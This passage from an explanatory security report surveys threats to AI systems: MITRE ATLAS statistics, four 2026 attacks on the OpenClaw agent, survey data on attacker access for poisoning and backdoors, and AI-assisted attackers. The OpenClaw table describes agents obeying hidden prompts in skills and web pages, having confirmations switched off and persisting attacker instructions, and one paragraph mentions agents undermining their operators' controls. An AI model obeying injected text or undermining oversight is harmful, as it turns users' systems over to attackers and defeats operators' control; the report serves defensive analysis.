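By these definitions, EchoLeak was a demonstration, because Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers. The grades help a defender separate laboratory results from attacks that criminals use, but they don't measure frequency. A technique that one attacker used once gets the same grade as one that thousands use every day. A technique may also stay graded "demonstrated" because its victims never noticed it.

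The catalogue is growing quickly. The release dated 27 May (MITRE, 2026) has one and a half times as many techniques as the one from the previous September.

| | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 16 |
| Techniques | 66 | 101 |
| Case studies | 33 | 57 |

The figures for tactics and techniques come from MITRE's data, and the count of 57 case studies comes from CyberDefenders. EC-Council, a training company, counts 170 techniques, probably because it includes sub-techniques, the narrower variants that ATLAS lists under some techniques.

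This growth depends partly on who contributes, so it doesn't show that attacks have increased by half. The September 2025 release added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, most of them about agents, after MITRE worked with the security company Zenity. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) lists 16 other contributors, including banks, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike. It also reports that ATLAS is now released monthly and that visitors to its website can now filter techniques by grade.

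### Four attacks on OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can run commands, read files and send messages on its user's computer without asking for approval at each step. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four attacks on it. Security researchers had found or demonstrated all four within ten days.

| Date | How the attacker gets in | What happens next | Result |
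|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January | The user has left the agent's control page open to the internet | The attacker reads passwords in the settings file and gives the agent orders through its chat window | Full control of the container (an isolated environment) in which the agent runs |
| 26 January | The user installs a "skill", an add-on from a public registry, with a hidden prompt | The agent follows the prompt | The attacker's code runs on the user's computer |
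| 1 February | The user clicks a link to a malicious page | The page uses the victim's browser to change the agent's settings and turn off requests for confirmation | Commands run outside the isolated environment |
| 3 February | The agent reads a web page with hidden instructions | The agent runs a script, which adds instructions to its future sessions | The attacker can keep sending it commands |

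The researcher behind the poisoned skill also exploited a registry flaw that made the skill look trustworthy, and the registry recorded more than 4,000 downloads of it in an hour.

MITRE broke each attack into steps and matched the steps to ATLAS techniques. The web page attack, for instance, starts with an indirect prompt injection, then calls a tool, and ends by altering instructions to keep the attacker in control. MITRE then drew all four attacks as paths in one graph. The techniques that recurred across the investigations were direct and indirect prompt injection, tool calls, and changes to the agent's settings. In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) calls these "chokepoint techniques". A control that blocks a step shared by several paths stops all of them, as well as new attacks that start differently but need the same step later.

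Judging by MITRE's summaries, withdrawing all powerful tools once the agent has read outside text, the rule behind Dongol's proof, would stop the web page attack. It would also stop the poisoned skill if the software treated skills as outside text, which OpenClaw did not, since skills ran with all the agent's permissions. It wouldn't stop the person at the open control page, whose orders arrive in the user's own chat window, or the malicious link, which changes the settings without involving the model. Stopping those two would require a login for the control page and settings that a web page can't change, so three controls would be enough for the four attacks.

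Two attacks can use the same technique and still need different controls. Prompt injection through the open control page and prompt injection through a web page are both forms of one ATLAS technique, but requiring a login stops only the first, and restricting outside text stops only the second. Before relying on one control against several attacks, a defender has to check that the attacks share a step and that the control acts on that step in each of them.

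MITRE also lists mitigations for the techniques, but the number of techniques a mitigation applies to is a poor guide to how well it works against any of them. "Guardrails", which include filters on what the agent reads, appear most often, followed by restrictions on tool use when the agent handles untrusted data. In Ma and colleagues' adaptive tests, however, restrictive designs did better than filters.

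MITRE had no mitigation yet for malicious links, escape from the isolated environment or changes to the agent's settings, and marked the entry for each "Still Under Investigation". Together, these three techniques make up most of the malicious link attack, and changing the agent's settings was one of the recurring techniques.

MITRE uses the frequency and maturity of techniques to judge which attacks are most likely. Four attacks are a small sample for that, especially since researchers chose what to look for. The graph is better evidence about how attacks on OpenClaw work than about how often they will happen. Defenders can still use it to choose controls, because a control on a step that several attack paths share helps against all of them.

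### How often attackers have the access they need

A catalogue of attacks doesn't show how many organisations each attack could affect. Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry to find out. They asked what a third party, meaning anyone outside the company and its clients, could see or change. They then compared the answers with the access that six well-studied attacks require.

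| Attack | Access a third party needs | Share of participants whose systems allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| White-box evasion | Model and inputs | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | Inputs | 34.6% |
| Copying a model | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |

The sixth attack, attribute inference, is an attempt to learn a sensitive property of the training data, and it usually requires the model's parameters. In 7.7 per cent of cases, anyone could obtain the model. Most commonly, in 32.8 per cent of cases, third parties could query the model and see its answers but nothing else. In another 25.1 per cent, they had no access at all.

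These figures suggest that most organisations should prepare for someone who queries the model before they prepare for someone who edits the training data directly. But attackers may also be able to reach the data at its source, since some participants whose training data were closed to outsiders had collected most of it from public sources. Almost half of all participants (48.1 per cent) fine-tuned models from third parties, so a backdoor in a downloaded model could affect far more companies than an attacker with direct access to their data.

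Researchers often assumed that attackers had more access than they did. Of the 16 poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues considered, 13 let the attacker alter 10 to 30 per cent of the training data, and the others allowed more. The study's participants usually took either none or a large share of their data from public sources, and fewer than 10.7 per cent fell within the range that most papers studied. Souly and colleagues found that the percentage matters less for backdoors in language models. It still matters for a company that trains a small classifier on its own records.

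Query limits also differed from those in research. About 16 per cent of participants allowed fewer than 100 queries, and about as many allowed an unlimited number. Only 4.8 per cent allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range in which 8 of 11 published black-box evasion attacks worked. An attack that needs 1,000 queries was possible against about 24 per cent of the systems, and one that needs 100 was possible against about 29 per cent, so a tenfold reduction in queries within this range puts few additional systems at risk. An attack that needs only a few queries could affect up to 44 per cent.

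Researchers had given little attention to some kinds of access. In 7.4 per cent of cases, outsiders could submit inputs but see no outputs, so they would have to prepare an attack on a surrogate model and hope that it also worked on the target. In about 10 per cent, they could see outputs but not choose the inputs, so they could copy the model only by collecting the answers it gave to other people.

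The survey measures opportunity, which is only one part of the probability of an attack. An open query interface is no use to an attacker who has nothing to gain from the model. The figures exclude access by employees or clients, so they don't cover the bank's insider. About a quarter of participants left at least one access question unanswered, so the true shares may be higher. Grosse and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts and social media, and three quarters of the participants' companies had headquarters in Europe or North America. They also left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so their results are weak evidence about today's agents, which read strangers' emails as part of their normal work.

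Attackers with the access needed for the methods in research papers may still prefer a simpler one. The cropped and blurred phishing pages that Vassilev and colleagues describe come from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), a study by Apruzzese and colleagues. A defender who accepts its argument should test the system against simple manipulations before complex ones.

### Attacks that nobody reports

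ATLAS can include an attack only after someone has noticed it and described it in public. Victims often have little reason to publish what happened, and some attacks leave few traces. Suppose owners notice and report half of all prompt injections that delete files, but only one in 50 membership inference attacks, which look like ordinary queries. Ten reports of these prompt injections would then represent 20 attacks, while two reports of membership inference would represent 100. A defender who ranked the attacks by number of reports would wrongly put prompt injection first.

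The record also depends on how analysts classify what they see. *A Graph-Based Approach* points out that one technique can serve several tactics and that related techniques often use the same low-level operations, so a single action on its own may fit more than one technique. For example, when an agent opens its own settings file, it could be starting up normally, or an attacker could be looking for passwords. Analysts need to see the steps before and after to tell the difference, and a company that keeps few logs may not have recorded them.

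Catalogues also lag behind new attacks. Aim Security described EchoLeak in June 2025, and ATLAS added its entry for leaking data through an agent's tools that September. MITRE has since become faster and published the OpenClaw investigation 15 days after the first attack, although three techniques still had no mitigation. Monthly releases should mean that a technique enters ATLAS sooner after its discovery, but they can't help with attacks that nobody has disclosed.

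ATLAS also covers some attacks better than others. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) finds it strongest on prompt injection, attacks on the documents a model retrieves, tampering with models and their suppliers, and agents that wrongly trust one another. A company whose main risk is something else, such as an attacker slowly copying its model by collecting the model's answers, should not take a short list of case studies as a sign of safety.

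A full list of techniques can mislead as well. Security teams often count the techniques they have some way to detect and report the total as their coverage. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense examined 144 detection rules for Windows and concluded that matching rules to ATT&CK techniques doesn't show how good the detection is. A team that catches one crude injection could mark "prompt injection" as covered. It would learn more by testing each control with an adaptive attack and recording the result beside the technique.

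MITRE operates a database where organisations can share AI incidents. The US government has also begun to ask some companies for reports. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, three agencies published in October 2026 ten voluntary practices for developers of the most advanced models. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and include notifying the government.

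These practices apply when an agent in training or evaluation acts without instructions and undermines its operator's controls, whether or not an outside attacker is involved. A bank that lost money because thieves evaded its classifier would therefore have no reason to follow the practices, and the attack might never appear in a public catalogue.

### When AI does the attacker's work

Past incidents are a poor guide to the future if attacks become much cheaper. An attack on a small shop might take a specialist 40 hours at $100 an hour and bring in $1,000. Nobody would attempt it for profit, so a record of the previous ten years would show no such attacks. If software could do the same work for $50, the attack would become profitable, even though the shop and its defences had not changed.

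Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined how attackers use Anthropic's models. The attackers mostly targeted ordinary computer systems, so the researchers classified their methods with ATT&CK instead of ATLAS. According to IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026), the study covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 used AI to prepare attacks, for example to write malware. Only 54 used it to move through a network after breaking in, which requires more skill.

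Anthropic rated 33 per cent of attackers as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56 per cent in the second. Attackers also shifted from using AI to get into systems towards using it once they were inside. Anthropic concludes that AI now lets less skilled attackers do work that used to require expertise.

The evidence has several weaknesses. The 832 banned accounts exclude attackers Anthropic didn't catch and those it had too little detail about. Part of the rise may reflect better detection of serious attackers. Anthropic assigned the risk ratings itself. Someone who asks for help with an attack hasn't necessarily carried it out.

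In Anthropic's data, the number of techniques an attacker used hardly indicated their skill, although security teams have often judged skill this way. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Whether attackers used a chat window, an API or a coding tool didn't help distinguish them either. The stage of the attack at which they used AI was a better sign of which attackers were higher-risk.

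Attacker levels based partly on the number of skilled people, such as RAND's, may need revision. If one person with software can do the work of ten specialists, a developer that prepares for small groups of amateurs may face attacks it expected only from criminal syndicates. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's automated search for jailbreaks replaces many hours of expert work with queries.

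AI reduces some obstacles to an attack more than others. It can write thousands of variations of an injection, but it can't give an outsider access to a closed training set. A bank could go through its list of unlikely attacks and ask what currently prevents each one. If an attack takes too much skilled work, a low rate in the past is weak evidence that the rate will stay low. The past rate is a better guide if the attacker needs a stolen card for every attempt, or a contract to supply the bank's data.

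Catalogues are starting to record these changes. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists October additions to ATT&CK, including techniques that involve AI and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. A company that uses a learned component may therefore need both ATLAS, for attacks on the component, and ATT&CK, for attacks on the systems around it. The OpenClaw attacker, for example, read passwords from a settings file and barely needed the model.

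### Official requirements

Under official guidance, organisations should manage these risks but mostly have to rank them themselves. In the United States, NIST has been writing the Cyber AI Profile, a guide that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. NIST released a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and accepted comments until 30 January 2026 (Farmer, 2026, *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*). The draft has three parts, on protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and preparing for attackers who use AI. The bank's classifier belongs mainly to the first part, but attacks on it that AI makes cheaper belong to the third. NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026, according to Collins (2025, *NIST Releases Draft AI Cybersecurity Framework for Public Comment*).

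On 9 November 2026, NIST also published a draft successor to its taxonomy report by Vassilev and colleagues. The draft replaces "AI" with "SI" because an executive order told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in official documents.

Grosse and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act, which is binding, requires assessments of security and vulnerabilities. This makes realistic attacker models a legal matter as well as a technical one. Article 15 applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those employers use to select job applicants. These systems must resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The article requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

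The Act requires security measures to suit the circumstances and the risks, but it doesn't specify how many queries an attacker should have in a test or what success rate is acceptable. A provider therefore has to decide which risks are serious, and could base that decision on evidence about access, past incidents and cost. A written attacker model would let a regulator see what the provider assumed.

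The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July gave providers more time to prepare. It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as machinery. The bank's classifier is probably outside Article 15, because the Act exempts fraud detection from its high-risk category for credit scoring.
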